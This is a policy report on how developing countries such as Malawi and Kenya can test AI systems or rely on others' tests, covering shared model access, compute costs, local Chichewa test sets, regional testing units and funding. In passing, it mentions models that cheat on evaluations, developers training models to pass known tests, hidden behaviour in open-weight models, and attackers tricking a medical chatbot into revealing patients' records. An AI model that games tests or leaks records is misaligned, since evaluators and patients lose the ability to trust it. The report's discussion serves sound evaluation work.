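A state that relies on others' test results needs to know exactly which version an institute tested and to hear about any change before it takes effect. The developer of a closed model can change it overnight, and the supplier of the chatbot can change the chatbot's instructions or switch to another model. By contrast, a chemical sample stays the same while laboratories analyse it, and a drug company normally needs approval for a significant change to its product.

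Others' test results are easier to rely on for open-weight models, because a downloaded copy stays the same until its owner alters it. But an old result can still become wrong as people find better ways to use the model. A model that could not complete a cyberattack on its own in January might complete one in June with new software around it.

#### Reports are often secret

The OPCW does not disclose which laboratories took part in an analysis, but it receives their full results. A medicines authority that relies on WHO can read the confidential assessment, but a government that relies on an AI safety institute may get only a published summary or the developer's announcement that a test took place.

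*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024), a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives two reasons why sharing test results more widely is difficult. Companies may be less willing to let an institute test their models if they know it will pass on the results. Governments may also want to withhold findings that bear on national security, such as how well a model carries out cyberattacks. Adan, Guest and Araujo think institutes can more safely share testing software, definitions of AI incidents, and advice on which models to test and what to test them for.

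Medicines regulators deal with the first problem by asking for the company's consent and promising confidentiality. AI safety institutes could do the same. A large country could make consent a condition of buying a company's products, but Malawi is too small a customer to insist on it alone.

#### The testers belong to states

AI safety institutes each answer to their own government, whereas WHO and the OPCW answer to nearly every government. The American institute openly promotes American interests. Even a trusted tester can lose access to new models, as AISI did in September 2026.

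Strong regulators of medicines also belong to countries with large drug industries, and other countries rely on them anyway. These regulators have good reason to be careful because their own citizens take the same drugs. AISI has a similar reason to be careful when it tests for cyberattack risks, which its own country also faces, but less reason when it tests in Chichewa, which few people there speak. An institute might also keep quiet about a weakness that its own intelligence services wanted to exploit.

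The OPCW's list includes laboratories in the United States, Russia, China and Iran, so the OPCW has some choice when rival states distrust each other's scientists. No comparable list exists for AI. Until one does, a state that relies on others' results could look for findings shared by institutes whose governments have different interests, and it should check that those institutes did not all use the same test set.

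### Tiered membership of the Network

If some states test and others mostly rely, the Network could give them different roles. Adan, Guest and Araujo proposed three tiers shortly before its first meeting in November 2024:

| Tier | Who could join | Rights |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Countries with an established AI safety institute or equivalent | Vote, lead working groups and use all shared resources |
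| Associate | Countries whose government work on AI safety is at an early stage | Join working groups, use some resources and observe decisions |
| Observer | Other countries, international organisations, universities and companies | Join particular projects and use some resources |

Core members would have to help run the Network, for example by hosting meetings, and protect shared material with strong cybersecurity. The countries with the most developed institutes, probably the UK and the US, would have permanent places in a small secretariat, and one to three other core members would join them in rotation. The proposal would let the Network admit many more countries without giving them all a veto or access to its most sensitive files.

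It is unclear whether Kenya would be a core member. It has an institute, which would qualify it, but the paper also describes core members as countries that have shown a strong commitment, for example by setting up a "well-resourced" institute. Malawi would probably start as an observer.

The tiers alone would not make it much easier for countries to rely on others' results. Associates would get only some of the Network's resources, and these might not include test reports. The paper also advises against giving the whole Network access to unreleased models, partly because the information is sensitive and some members have weaker security. An associate tier designed for countries that rely on others' tests would promise them specific things, such as a confidential summary of each test, the identity of the model version tested and a contact who could answer questions.

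#### Would the tiers become permanent?

A country in a lower tier could get stuck there. Institutes learn to test by running tests, and core members would lead most of that work, so an associate would have few chances to learn the skills it needed for promotion. Existing core members would also decide who joined them, and each new member would dilute their votes. The proposal has no procedure for moving up, although it predicts that the secretariat will rotate more as other countries build strong institutes.

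The International Atomic Energy Agency's board illustrates the danger. It reserves seats for the ten countries most advanced in nuclear technology. Membership can change in principle, but the outgoing board decides which countries qualify.

Medicines regulation offers a better model. Guidance used to refer to "stringent" regulators, a label that depended largely on membership of an international body dominated by rich countries. WHO has been replacing it with "WHO-listed authority", which is based on an assessment of the regulator's performance. The Network could likewise publish what a country must demonstrate for each kind of test, let any country try to qualify, and demote members that fail.

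Open rules may still leave the same countries at the top. The OPCW's tests are open to every member, yet Algeria's laboratory was the first in Africa to gain designation since 2006. To give newcomers a realistic chance, the Network would have to let them run models in joint exercises while they were still associates.

### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes creating an International AI Organization to certify whether each country regulates AI to an agreed minimum standard. It would check each country's laws and ability to enforce them, and leave national regulators to inspect companies. Countries with leading developers could then join without exposing their companies' secrets to foreign inspectors.

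Participating states would enforce the system through trade. They would refuse imports of products that contain AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. They might have to adopt these restrictions to get certified themselves. Enforcement would then be the default, and a government that wanted to spare an ally would have to break the rules.

Aviation already works partly like this. An international organisation audits how well countries oversee air safety, and the United States can bar the airlines of a country that falls short. The auditors also organise help, as in Kyrgyzstan, where experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained staff after a 2016 audit.

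The most useful part of the plan for lower-resource states is an option for a government that could not afford its own regulator to ask the organisation to monitor its AI companies, while keeping the power to punish them. Other countries might trust the organisation's monitoring more than the government's own. Hans Blix, as head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, compared its inspections to those of a lift company, and remarked that a sign saying the owner had inspected the lift might be less credible than one from the company.

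Certification would show that the exporting country supervised its developers, but not whether a particular chatbot was safe in Chichewa, which is the Malawian ministry's question. The proposal's example rules cover models trained with more than 10²⁴ calculations, so a small model adapted for clinics could fall below the threshold.

The trade restrictions could also hurt the countries that the monitoring service would help. A Malawian company might lose its foreign customers because Malawi's government was slow to pass a law, while a Malawian ban on American AI would barely affect an American developer. Trager and colleagues want non-frontier states on the organisation's board and a cheap route to certification, both of which would reduce this risk.

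Nobody has created such an organisation, and powerful states would have to accept its judgement of their own regulators. Its proponents acknowledge that these states' interests diverge more on AI than on aviation or nuclear power. They suggest a smaller group could start first, but that would again leave most countries to join a system that others had designed.

### What a relying state still has to do

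A government that relies on others needs far less capacity than one that tests frontier models. It still needs:

- an official with the power to refuse, limit or switch off an AI system
- someone who can read a test report and notice that it covers the wrong version, language or use
- local reviewers and a private set of questions for the risks that nobody else has tested
- contracts that give the government the right to test a system and advance notice of changes
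- a way for users to report harmful answers, and somebody who reads the reports.

A small team could probably do this for several ministries and hire doctors, teachers or fraud investigators by the day.

#### Choosing a chatbot

Suppose two suppliers each offer Malawi's health ministry a medical chatbot. Chatbot A runs on a small open-weight model, costs less and can keep patients' data in Malawi. Chatbot B runs on a large commercial model. In the suppliers' own English tests, each chatbot gave unsafe answers to about 1% of medical questions.

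The ministry first decides how it will use the chatbot. Nurses will read each answer before a patient acts on it, so the ministry sets a 5% limit on unsafe answers. It would set a much lower limit if patients used the chatbot alone.

The ministry then looks at foreign evidence. AISI has found that the model behind Chatbot B is good at cyberattacks. That finding matters to whoever protects Malawi's networks, but it hardly affects the ministry's choice, since attackers can use the model whether or not the clinics do. The ministry does need to know whether outsiders could trick the chatbot into revealing patients' records. Foreign tests of similar systems can suggest which attacks to try, but the supplier has to show that its own system withstands them.

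No foreign institute has tested either chatbot in Chichewa, so the ministry has Malawian nurses and doctors write 400 questions and mark the answers.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers in the suppliers' English tests | 1% | 1% |
| Unsafe answers to 400 Chichewa questions | 32 (8%) | 6 (1.5%) |
| Plausible range for the true rate in Chichewa | 6% to 11% | 1% to 3% |
| Within the 5% limit? | No | Yes |

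If the ministry had relied on the English results, it would have bought the cheaper chatbot and exceeded its own limit. This test costs about $2,150 at the prices assumed for the ten-language test, if each question takes ten minutes to write and each answer takes three minutes to mark.

The ministry chooses Chatbot B for ten clinics but does not yet allow it to recommend doses for children. If both chatbots had failed the test, the ministry could have bought neither. The contract requires the supplier to give 30 days' notice before any change of model. The ministry can then repeat the test for about $410, because it already has the questions.

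The test could still miss a rare danger. A chatbot that gave no unsafe answers to 400 questions could give them as often as about 0.75% of the time, or 750 times in every 100,000 answers. The ministry therefore has nurses report bad answers after the launch, just as medicines authorities collect reports of side effects.

### Is testing a good use of scarce public money?

A government with too few nurses has an obvious objection to running its own AI tests. If a national AI safety institute employed 15 specialists at $40,000 a year each, their salaries alone would come to $600,000, enough to pay 150 nurses at $4,000 each. The nurses would certainly treat patients, whereas the institute might spend years repeating tests that AISI had already run.

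Debt complicates the choice between testing and relying on others' results. Grigorian argues in *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* that many indebted governments have little room for costly policies to build up an AI industry, but can still benefit from adopting AI if they improve governance. The article is about industrial policy, but its point about debt applies equally to an expensive testing laboratory. Adan, Guest and Araujo think it might be wasteful for every country to set up its own institute, and mention regional institutes as an alternative.

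The objection is much weaker against the ministry's own test. If the clinics ask 100,000 questions a year, choosing Chatbot B over Chatbot A avoids about 6,500 unsafe answers a year. In the first year, the test costs about 33 cents per unsafe answer avoided, ignoring the difference in the chatbots' prices. Nurses would catch many of these answers, but even if only one in a hundred would have harmed somebody, the test would cost about $33 per case of harm avoided.

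The ministry should also ask whether it needs a chatbot at all. If the money would do more good spent on malaria drugs, it can skip both the chatbot and the test. Nurses and patients can still use free chatbots on their phones, so a small test of the most popular ones might then be worth more than a test of the system the ministry had planned to buy.

Spending on specialists who can interpret foreign reports about cyberattacks is harder to judge. Malawi cannot change what a frontier model can do, so these reports are useful only if somebody acts on them, for example by repairing the software that banks and hospitals use. A government that cannot yet afford the repairs would probably do better to put money toward them before hiring specialists.

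## How could model access, computing power, tools and staff be shared?

Computing power and testing software are easier to share than skilled staff and access to closed models. A scheme that offered poorer countries only software and computing time would still leave them short of staff and model access.

### What testers in developing countries lack

*Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a February 2026 brief by Dias for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, draws on interviews with 20 practitioners in Africa, Latin America, and East and Southeast Asia. They work in AI assurance, which includes evaluation as well as audits, certificates and checks on how companies manage risk.

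Many of them named a lack of computing power as a major obstacle. Training is expensive, there are few courses, and skilled people often emigrate. Budgets are small too. Dias puts the initial allocations for AI trust and safety at about $2 million in India and $7 million in Brazil. In 2025 the AI safety institutes got $82 million in the US, $65 million in the UK, $51 million in the EU and $36.5 million in Canada. These sums pay for different things, so the comparison is rough.

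Demand for testing is also weak. According to one interviewee, most companies in the Global South that pay for assurance have foreign clients and are responding to foreign laws such as the EU's AI Act. Governments may hesitate to pass similar laws. The EU has faced threats of tariffs over its rules for foreign AI companies, and a country that depends on aid would find such threats harder to resist.

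Dias advises governments to start with a national assessment of AI risks and focus on critical uses such as health care, education and finance. Governments that find technical tests too difficult can instead check a supplier's procedures against an international standard for managing AI risks, such as ISO/IEC 42001. This costs little, because a buyer such as Malawi's health ministry could ask the supplier for a certificate. But a company with excellent procedures could still sell a chatbot that gives the wrong dose when it answers in Chichewa.

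### Model access

#### Direct accounts

Adan and colleagues want every institute in a joint exercise to have its own access to the models. For a closed model, the developer could give each institute an account and a monthly allowance of tokens. Institutes can already buy ordinary accounts, but for testing they also need permission to attack the model's safeguards and a guarantee that the model will not change during the test.

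Researchers who probe models without permission risk losing their accounts or receiving legal threats. Adan and colleagues cite proposals for a "safe harbour" to protect them. This protection would matter more to a small institute than to AISI, which can call on government lawyers and has direct contacts at the developers.

The guarantee matters because nominally the same model can have different abilities when offered by different companies, for instance if one has compressed it to save money. NAAIMES recommends trying a few questions first and comparing the results with the developer's published scores. This check helps little in languages for which the developer hasn't published scores.

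#### Multi-year terms

Adan and colleagues also ask developers for renewable access for several years. A three-year agreement could set the token allowance, protect the institute's right to publish, and list the only grounds on which the developer may close the account. The institute could then hire staff without worrying that a critical report would end their work.

The research credits that African projects have used come with no such promise. Even a good contract would not have preserved foreign testers' access in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from two of its models. An institute should therefore keep copies of a few open-weight models so it can continue some of its work if it loses access to closed ones.

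#### Supervised access to a model's internals

An evaluator with an ordinary user account cannot see what happens inside a model. The evaluator can instead write analysis software for the developer to run on its own computers, so that the model's weights stay with the developer. The developer's staff check the results for trade secrets before sending them back. Alternatively, the evaluator can work at the developer's offices.

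Adan and colleagues recommend access to a model's internals where an evaluation requires it, but none of the African projects they studied documents such access to a closed model. Supervising this access takes time from the developer's engineers, who may prefer to spend it on a large institute. The developer may also see the test and train its next model to pass it.

A small institute could first learn the methods on open-weight models, which it can use without asking permission. It would then have a better case for supervised access, because it could tell the developer exactly what it wanted to measure.

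### Computing power

Testers need chips mainly for open-weight models. Dias estimates that medium-sized to large models need at least four to eight graphics processors with plenty of memory. The largest may need dozens, along with terabytes of storage and good cooling. Renting processors on Google's cloud costs about $500 to $64,000 a month, depending on their power.

The cost also depends on how much the tester wants to know. A ministry comparing two chatbots would need far less money and computing power than Stanford University's HELM project, which tested 30 models in 42 scenarios. HELM spent $38,001 on queries to closed models and used about 19,500 processor-hours for the open ones, which would cost $97,500 at $5 an hour.

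#### Renting or owning

Suppose a server with eight high-end chips costs $300,000 and lasts four years, and its power, cooling and maintenance cost $60,000 a year. Owning it costs $135,000 a year. Renting eight chips at $5 an hour each costs $40 an hour, so owning is cheaper only if the server runs for more than 3,375 hours a year, or 39% of the time. An institute that hosts a large model for two weeks every quarter would use 1,344 hours a year and pay about $54,000 in rent.

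If several countries shared a server, they could keep it busy enough to justify buying it. Digital Watch's *Open Forum #64 Local AI Policy Pathways for Sustainable Digital Economies* mentions two precedents for sharing, India's subsidised computing and Switzerland's sharing of supercomputers. Evaluators would need reserved hours on shared machines, because a university training a model could otherwise occupy the chips for weeks.

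Some governments might want their own server even if it costs more. A foreign cloud company can raise its prices or close an account, and privacy laws may forbid sending patients' records abroad. Dias describes how AICE Africa, a research organisation in Kenya, had to adopt costly techniques to assess AI safety without breaking such laws. One was federated learning, which trains a model on data that stays where it is. Anonymising the data could have protected privacy just as well for a fraction of the cost, so changing the law might save more money than buying chips would.

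Owning a data centre does not guarantee independence either. Tech Policy Press points out that a domestic company's data centre may still rely on Nvidia's chips, Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud services and OpenAI's models.

#### Buying together

Fabro Steibel, who heads the Brazilian institute ITS Rio, has proposed a "Gavi for AI", named after the alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries. He described Gavi as having three groups, which separately manage the money, decide what to buy and decide who gets it, according to Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI* (2025). Countries that buy together can negotiate better terms than they could alone.

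Gavi for AI was still an idea when he presented it in June 2025, although at the same meeting a Canadian official announced a smaller "equal compute network" with Britain. OpenAI's Ivy Lau-Schindewolf objected that everyone needed more computing power, so unequal access was not the only problem. Computing power would also be harder to divide than vaccines. Health officials can count the children who need a dose, but a computing alliance would have to choose between a university that wants to build a model and an institute that wants to test one.

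Evaluators might gain more if governments that buy AI services together bargained for model access. Thirty governments, for example, could make accounts for testers a condition of their joint contract.

### Free software and the Network's guide

Dias lists free tools besides Inspect and Moonshot, including Anthropic's Petri, as well as an OECD catalogue of test data and metrics. Two programmers with one of these tools, a public benchmark and a developer's account could probably get a first result within days. They could also repeat the test on each new version of the model.

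The Network's July 2026 guide explains how to make such a result reliable. In outline, NAAIMES advises evaluators to:

1. Decide why they are testing and exactly what they want to measure.
2. Choose a benchmark, and read some of its questions to check that they measure it.
3. Try a handful of questions to find errors in the setup.
4. Improve the instructions and settings on one part of the questions, and report only the results from another part that nobody has looked at.
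5. Ask each question several times, and record the model's version, its provider and all the settings.
6. Read the answers for signs that the model misunderstood, refused or cheated.

The fourth step prevents evaluators from adjusting the test until it gives a flattering result. As a starting point, NAAIMES suggests using two to five questions for the first trial, 70–80% of all the questions for improving the setup, and 20–30% for the final result.

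A test set may be too small to divide this way, and NAAIMES notes that its percentages are only a rule of thumb. If Malawi's health ministry kept only 100 of its 400 Chichewa questions for the final result, and Chatbot A again gave unsafe answers to 8% of them, the true rate could plausibly be from 4% to 15%. The ministry could no longer be confident that the chatbot exceeded its 5% limit. The ministry can use all 400 questions because it is testing a finished product as nurses will use it and has no settings to adjust.

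The guide covers automated tests of what models can do, but leaves out tests of safeguards and agents, and advice on interpreting the results. Inspect can also run agent tests, so a small team could have the software for a test without knowing how to run the test well. NAAIMES also says it is an open question what evaluators with little money should do first.

Free software does not supply local questions either. Dias describes how evaluators adapted BBQ, an American test of social bias, for India. Before they could test a model, they checked the original questions by hand, had people verify that the questions suited India, translated them into seven languages, had translators check the results and devised new metrics. Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian civil society group, brought together social workers, journalists and others to write roughly 1,000 Hindi prompts on hate speech and sexual crimes.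 They also found gaps in the international framework they had started from.

### Local test data

In November 2026 the UN's scientific panel on AI published its second thematic brief, on capacity building. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the panel says countries can gain AI capacity by using existing systems, running or adapting open models, or building their own. The panel concludes that data and the rules for managing them have the highest reuse value of any investment but currently attract the least money.

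According to UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, the panel also finds that countries can use test sets developed with native speakers to assess how AI systems perform in their own languages and settings.

The panel's conclusion about reuse, which covers data of all kinds, makes good sense for evaluation. Testers can reuse a good set of questions on the next model, although they need more computing time for each test. Reusing the questions is why the health ministries' second ten-language test would cost less than half as much as their first.

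Using data to improve models makes the data less useful for testing them. If Malawi publishes its Chichewa questions, developers can train on them and may produce better chatbots, but the ministry can no longer use those questions to test how a chatbot handles something new. The ministry could publish half the questions and keep the other half private. Neighbouring countries could use the private half if they agreed to protect it.

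Records of real conversations would be even more useful, because they contain questions that test writers would not think of. But Dias notes that a US privacy law prevents companies from giving personal communications to foreign authorities, even if anonymized, unless the two countries have a suitable agreement. A ministry might therefore be better off collecting conversations from its own clinics, with patients' consent.

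### Staff

Dias suggests that rich countries send experts to train local evaluators. Podar, Baffour and colleagues, young activists from the advocacy group Encode, wrote *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide* for governments attending the Paris summit of February 2025. It proposes fellowships, partnerships between institutions, and a study of what prevents countries in the Global South from setting up AI safety institutes.

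AI Safety Asia has already trained Indonesian officials, with two-day courses for directorate-level officials and four-day courses for the managers who carry out policy. Courses this short can help officials ask suppliers the right questions, but they can't teach someone to run a reliable evaluation.

Singapore launched a pilot in 2025 that gave people more practice by pairing 17 organisations that used AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Each pair tested a real product. Governments could copy this by pairing a health ministry with an experienced institute. The ministry's staff would do more of the work each time, until they needed help only with unusual problems.

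Secondments can go in both directions. A Kenyan engineer who spent six months at the UK's AISI could learn about tests that no one in Nairobi can run. A British engineer in Nairobi could train a team on the equipment it has. If the Kenyan engineer went first, the team would already have someone who could use the British engineer's advice.

The main danger of sending staff abroad is that the institute will lose them. An institute with three engineers loses a third of its engineering capacity while one is away, and loses it for good if that person takes a job abroad. It can ask staff to return and stay for a fixed period, but it also has to give them interesting work when they do. They could start by running the models in the Network's next joint exercise.

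### National and regional institutes

A regional institute can afford specialists whom each country would need for only a few weeks a year. It can also test an AI system once in a language that several countries share. But Africa has somewhere between 1,500 and 3,000 languages, and Southeast Asia about 1,200, so a single office could employ reviewers for only a small fraction of them.

A regional institute also has no authority over a national ministry. If it finds that a chatbot used by a ministry in Malawi is dangerous, a Malawian official still has to cancel the contract. Member governments may disagree about what to test first, and the host country may get more attention than the others. The institute could limit both problems by guaranteeing each member a certain number of tests a year.

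The best arrangement is probably to share engineers, software and computing power, and leave the final judgement of answers to national reviewers. Countries with large markets or many suppliers of their own would have more reason to set up a complete national institute.

#### Africa

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) proposes an AI safety institute for all of Africa. It would test models developed in Africa, study risks in the region and represent African priorities abroad. Most of the AI systems Africans use come from elsewhere, so a focus on African models would miss many of them. The proposal builds on Kenya's membership of the Network. Kenya's national institute remains the closest example of such an institute among the African cases that Adan and colleagues examined.

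#### Southeast Asia

Southeast Asian countries have more shared material. The regional association ASEAN has a guide to AI governance with a template for assessing risks. Singapore has organised an Asia-Pacific competition to find failures in AI models, and AI Singapore has built SEA-HELM, a benchmark in several Southeast Asian languages. Even with these resources, a ministry needs someone to carry out its own tests.

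*From dialogue to delivery* (Russo, O'Connor and colleagues, 2026) reports on a series of OECD workshops with governments in the region. Participants wanted to know what to do first, how to coordinate their ministries and how to adapt advice to their own countries. They no longer needed help defining principles.

#### Wider networks

In 2024, the UN's advisory body on AI proposed a global network to provide researchers with computing power and data, according to Capacity Media's *UN experts propose global AI framework to foster equitable development*. UNCTAD (2025), the UN's trade and development body, suggested a similar hub modelled on the UN's Climate Technology Centre and Network, which coordinates technical help for developing countries.

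A UN-linked network for AI capacity building has begun to form. Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity*, from the India AI Impact Summit of February 2026, lists 14 countries that have nominated institutions, including Kenya, Ethiopia, Rwanda, India, China and Brazil. Twelve of the 14 are outside the AI safety institutes' Network. The exceptions are Kenya, a member, and Slovakia, which belongs to the EU. However, nominating an institution takes little effort, and the list does not show that any of the institutions has received computing power or run a test.

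### The nuclear test-ban precedent

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions. It has not entered into force, but its 187 signatories already share a monitoring system that few of them could have built alone. The system detects shock waves in the ground, sound in the air and oceans, and radioactive material. It will have 337 facilities when complete, and CTBTO, the organisation that runs it, reports that almost 90% are fully operational.

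The facilities send their data to a centre in Vienna, where analysts look for signs of an explosion. The centre passes the raw data and its analysis to National Data Centres, whose experts advise their own governments. Each government decides for itself what happened, and the staff in Vienna do not accuse anyone of breaking the treaty.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization's budget for 2025 was $139.31 million (CTBTO, 2025), an average of about $745,000 per signatory for access to data from around the world.

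#### Getting countries to use the data

Access to data is of little use to a country without people who can analyse it. In 2009, CTBTO began giving computer equipment to national data centres, mainly in developing countries, and almost 70 had received it by 2023 (CTBTO 2023). It also trained experts from nine countries, including Mali, Namibia and Paraguay, in a four-week practical course in Vienna in early 2014 (CTBTO, *More national data centre experts trained*).

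These figures count equipment and courses, but do not show how many centres analyse data regularly or what happened to centres that had too few trained staff. CTBTO's later work suggests that the first deliveries did not solve the problem. In 2022 it launched NDCs4All, a programme that combines equipment with training, support and secure accounts for accessing the data. It has since presented a checklist that national centres can use to assess their own work.

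States still needed help in 2025. CTBTO installed equipment in eight more states and brought national experts to Vienna with money from the EU and Italy (CTBTO, 2025). Two new national centres opened that year, 16 years after the first equipment programme began (CTBTO, 2026). A plan for sharing AI evaluation should therefore budget for many years of training after it delivers the computers.

#### A shared archive of AI tests

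AI safety institutes could share the records of their tests. An institute with good model access would run a test and archive the questions, answers and settings. National teams would then read the answers given in their own languages and reach their own conclusions. A Kenyan team, for instance, could mark the Kiswahili answers by Kenya's own definition of fraud without paying to run the model again.

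The comparison has limits. Shock waves reach a monitoring station without anyone's permission, but a developer can refuse to let an institute test its model. A station also records whatever happens, whereas an AI test records only answers to questions somebody thought to ask. Records of a successful cyberattack could also help criminals. An archive could begin with less hazardous tests of open-weight models, such as tests of whether they give sound medical advice.

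### A ten-person regional unit

Suppose Malawi, Zambia, Mozambique and Tanzania set up a joint unit to test AI in Chichewa, Bemba, Portuguese and Kiswahili. The table shows what it might cost. All the prices are assumptions, including the average salary of $40,000, and local salaries could differ a great deal.

| Role or item | Work or assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Director | Agrees priorities with governments and access with developers | $50,000 |
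| Three evaluation engineers | Run the tests and maintain the software, $45,000 each | $135,000 |
| Security engineer | Protects test data and isolates AI agents from the internet | $45,000 |
| Statistician | Plans samples and analyses results | $40,000 |
| Two language leads | Recruit and train reviewers, $30,000 each | $60,000 |
| Doctor | Sets the standard for safe medical answers | $35,000 |
| Lawyer | Negotiates contracts and handles privacy rules | $35,000 |
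| Pensions, insurance and other payroll costs | 20% of salaries | $80,000 |
| Part-time reviewers and question writers | 3,750 hours at $20 an hour | $75,000 |
| Tokens | Closed models and automated judges | $10,000 |
| Rented chips | Eight chips for 1,000 hours at $5 an hour each | $40,000 |
| Office | Rent, power, internet and secure storage | $60,000 |
| Training and travel | Includes two three-month secondments | $60,000 |
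| Reserve | About 10% | $75,000 |
| **Total** | | **$800,000** |

If the four countries shared the cost equally, each would pay $200,000 a year, the cost of 50 nurses at $4,000 each. Salaries and payroll costs make up 60% of the total, while tokens and chips make up about 6%. The unit rents its chips because 1,000 hours of use a year is far too little to justify buying a server.

#### The first year

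The unit would spend the first three months hiring people, signing agreements and practising on public benchmarks. It could repeat the Kiswahili part of the Network's 2025 multilingual test and compare its results with the published ones, since the data and the models are available. A large difference would probably mean something was wrong with its setup.

If each question takes ten minutes to write and each chatbot answer takes three minutes to review, it could then do the following work in the remaining nine months.

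| Work | Quantity | Part-time hours |
|---|---|---|
| Write 600 questions in each of four languages | 2,400 questions | 400 |
| Test six popular chatbots three times | 43,200 answers, with one in five read twice | 2,592 |
| Compare two products for a ministry in each country | 1,600 questions and 3,200 answers | 427 |
| Test three agents on 50 fraud tasks, three times each, in Chichewa and Kiswahili | 900 runs, 15 minutes each | 225 |
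| Train reviewers | | 106 |
| **Total** | | **3,750** |

The planned tests would use less than $4,000 worth of tokens, leaving money for failed runs and experiments. Two people would independently read a fifth of the chatbots' answers so the statistician could see how often reviewers disagreed. An automated judge would also score all the answers. If it proved reliable in Portuguese but not in Bemba, the unit could move some of the budget for Portuguese reviewers to Bemba in the second year.

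With 600 answers per language, the unit could tell a chatbot that was unsafe 5% of the time from one that was unsafe 10% of the time, but it could not reliably tell 5% from 4%. It would also miss rare dangers, because the true rate could be as high as about 0.5% even if none of the 600 answers was unsafe.

#### What it could not test

The unit could not test whether a frontier model can break into a well-defended company network. One security engineer could isolate the agents in the fraud test, but could not also build a realistic network and keep replacing it as models improved. Testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen would require biologists and much stronger security. For both kinds of test, the four governments would have to rely on institutes such as AISI.

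It also could not test models before their release or look inside closed ones unless developers agreed. It could use its rented chips to practise finding hidden behaviour in open-weight models, but probably not in the first year, when its three engineers would be busy with other work.

The design is most vulnerable to losing those three engineers. If foreign companies hired two of them, the reviewers could keep reading old answers, but the unit would struggle to produce new ones. Doubling everyone's salary to compete would raise the total cost to about $1.3 million. It would be cheaper to use standard software such as Inspect and make sure each engineer can run every test, so that someone on secondment from another institute could step in.

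## Who would pay for capacity building, and what has been delivered?

In July 2025 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed a fund of $1 billion to $3 billion to give the least prepared countries a minimum level of AI capacity. In late November 2026 it was still a proposal. Governments, companies and foundations have promised training places, computing power and new organisations. Most of this help is for using AI, and little of it would enable a government to test a model.

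### The proposed Global Fund

Guterres described the fund in the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). The report sorts countries into five tiers. Countries in the lowest tier have few experts, unreliable electricity and internet connections, and usually no national AI strategy. Countries one tier up have basic computing power in a university or ministry and are trying out AI in fields such as health and farming. The fund would help a first group of countries move from the lowest tier to the next in two to four years.

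Many countries could qualify for the fund. In 2024, 59% of UN members and 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy. The UN classes 92 states as vulnerable because they are least developed, landlocked or small islands. If the fund divided its money equally among these 92, each would get $11 million to $33 million.

The $1 billion to $3 billion is only an initial commitment, and the report does not estimate the cost of meeting each country's needs. It defines the minimum capacity as skills, computing power, data, models, a national strategy and international cooperation, but does not list testing separately. A country could therefore reach the second tier with a strategy, a server and a chatbot in its clinics, but nobody able to check the chatbot's answers. A government could still spend its share of the skills and data money on reviewers and test questions.

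Testing would need only a small part of the fund. One per cent of $1 billion is $10 million, enough to run three regional units like the ten-person one described above for four years.

In early 2025, an African summit resolved to create a $60 billion AI fund, and the EU launched a plan for €200 billion of investment. Guterres warned that several such announcements did not identify a source of money, and that many funds served only one country or region. Even if the African fund covered all 54 countries on the continent, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might still get nothing.

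### Four ways to raise or spend the money

Governments and foundations would provide most of the fund's money through voluntary contributions. The report also lists several less familiar options, some better suited to evaluation than others.

Large technology platforms could donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. To raise $1 billion a year, they would need $2 trillion of transactions at the higher rate or $10 trillion at the lower one. This would follow the example of a charge on airline tickets that has raised more than $2.5 billion for the health agency Unitaid since 2006. Governments such as France's made that charge compulsory, but a technology company could stop donating at any time. Some donors would also be paying for tests of their own AI models, so the fund would have to keep them out of decisions about what to test.

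Bonds would make money available sooner. Donors to the vaccine alliance Gavi sign legally binding pledges for 10 to 20 years, and the World Bank sells bonds against those pledges. In its first five years, this arrangement nearly doubled Gavi's funding. Guterres suggests similar bonds for data centres, which need a lot of money at the start. An evaluation institute mainly needs to pay salaries year after year, so a binding ten-year pledge would help it more than a bond would, because it could then offer engineers permanent jobs.

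Creditors could also cancel debts if the debtor spent an equivalent amount on AI. The report says this would bring immediate relief to the debtor's budget, but that is doubtful. Suppose Malawi owes $10 million, and its creditor cancels the debt on condition that Malawi spends that amount on AI. Malawi gets useful equipment and can pay for some of it in its own currency, but it has no more money than before for other needs, such as nurses. If it could not have repaid the debt anyway, the swap might increase its spending.

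The fund could release grants in stages as countries met agreed targets. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria works this way and has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002. The difficulty for AI is choosing the target. If the fund paid for each completed test, an institute could run the same public benchmark repeatedly. The fund would do better to pay institutes for passing a proficiency test, such as finding flaws that another institute had planted in a model.

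One of the report's own examples shows how a target can mislead. The report praises a German training programme for officials because more than 87% of graduates "implemented national AI strategies within 18 months". One official cannot implement a national strategy, and the figure does not measure whether any graduate can tell a good safety test from a bad one.

Guterres spoke in Barbados on 23 November 2026, almost 17 months after the report. EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026) still describes the fund as his proposal and names no donor. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to raise the money or drop the idea.

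### The Bridgetown summit

Barbados and the UN held the Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown, the country's capital. Barbados is a small island state that buys AI from abroad and has little influence over the companies that build it. Its prime minister, Mia Mottley, had experience with this kind of campaign, having promoted since 2022 the Bridgetown Initiative to reform international finance.

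The organisers expected about 150 people, online or in person, but more than 250 took part, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua's report *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026). They came from governments, companies, AI safety institutes, universities and civil society. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), published three days earlier, reported that ministers from Norway and Finland would attend, a senior diplomat would represent the United States, and Chinese experts were expected. The organisers left military AI off the agenda and did not plan to negotiate an agreement.

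#### What Guterres proposed

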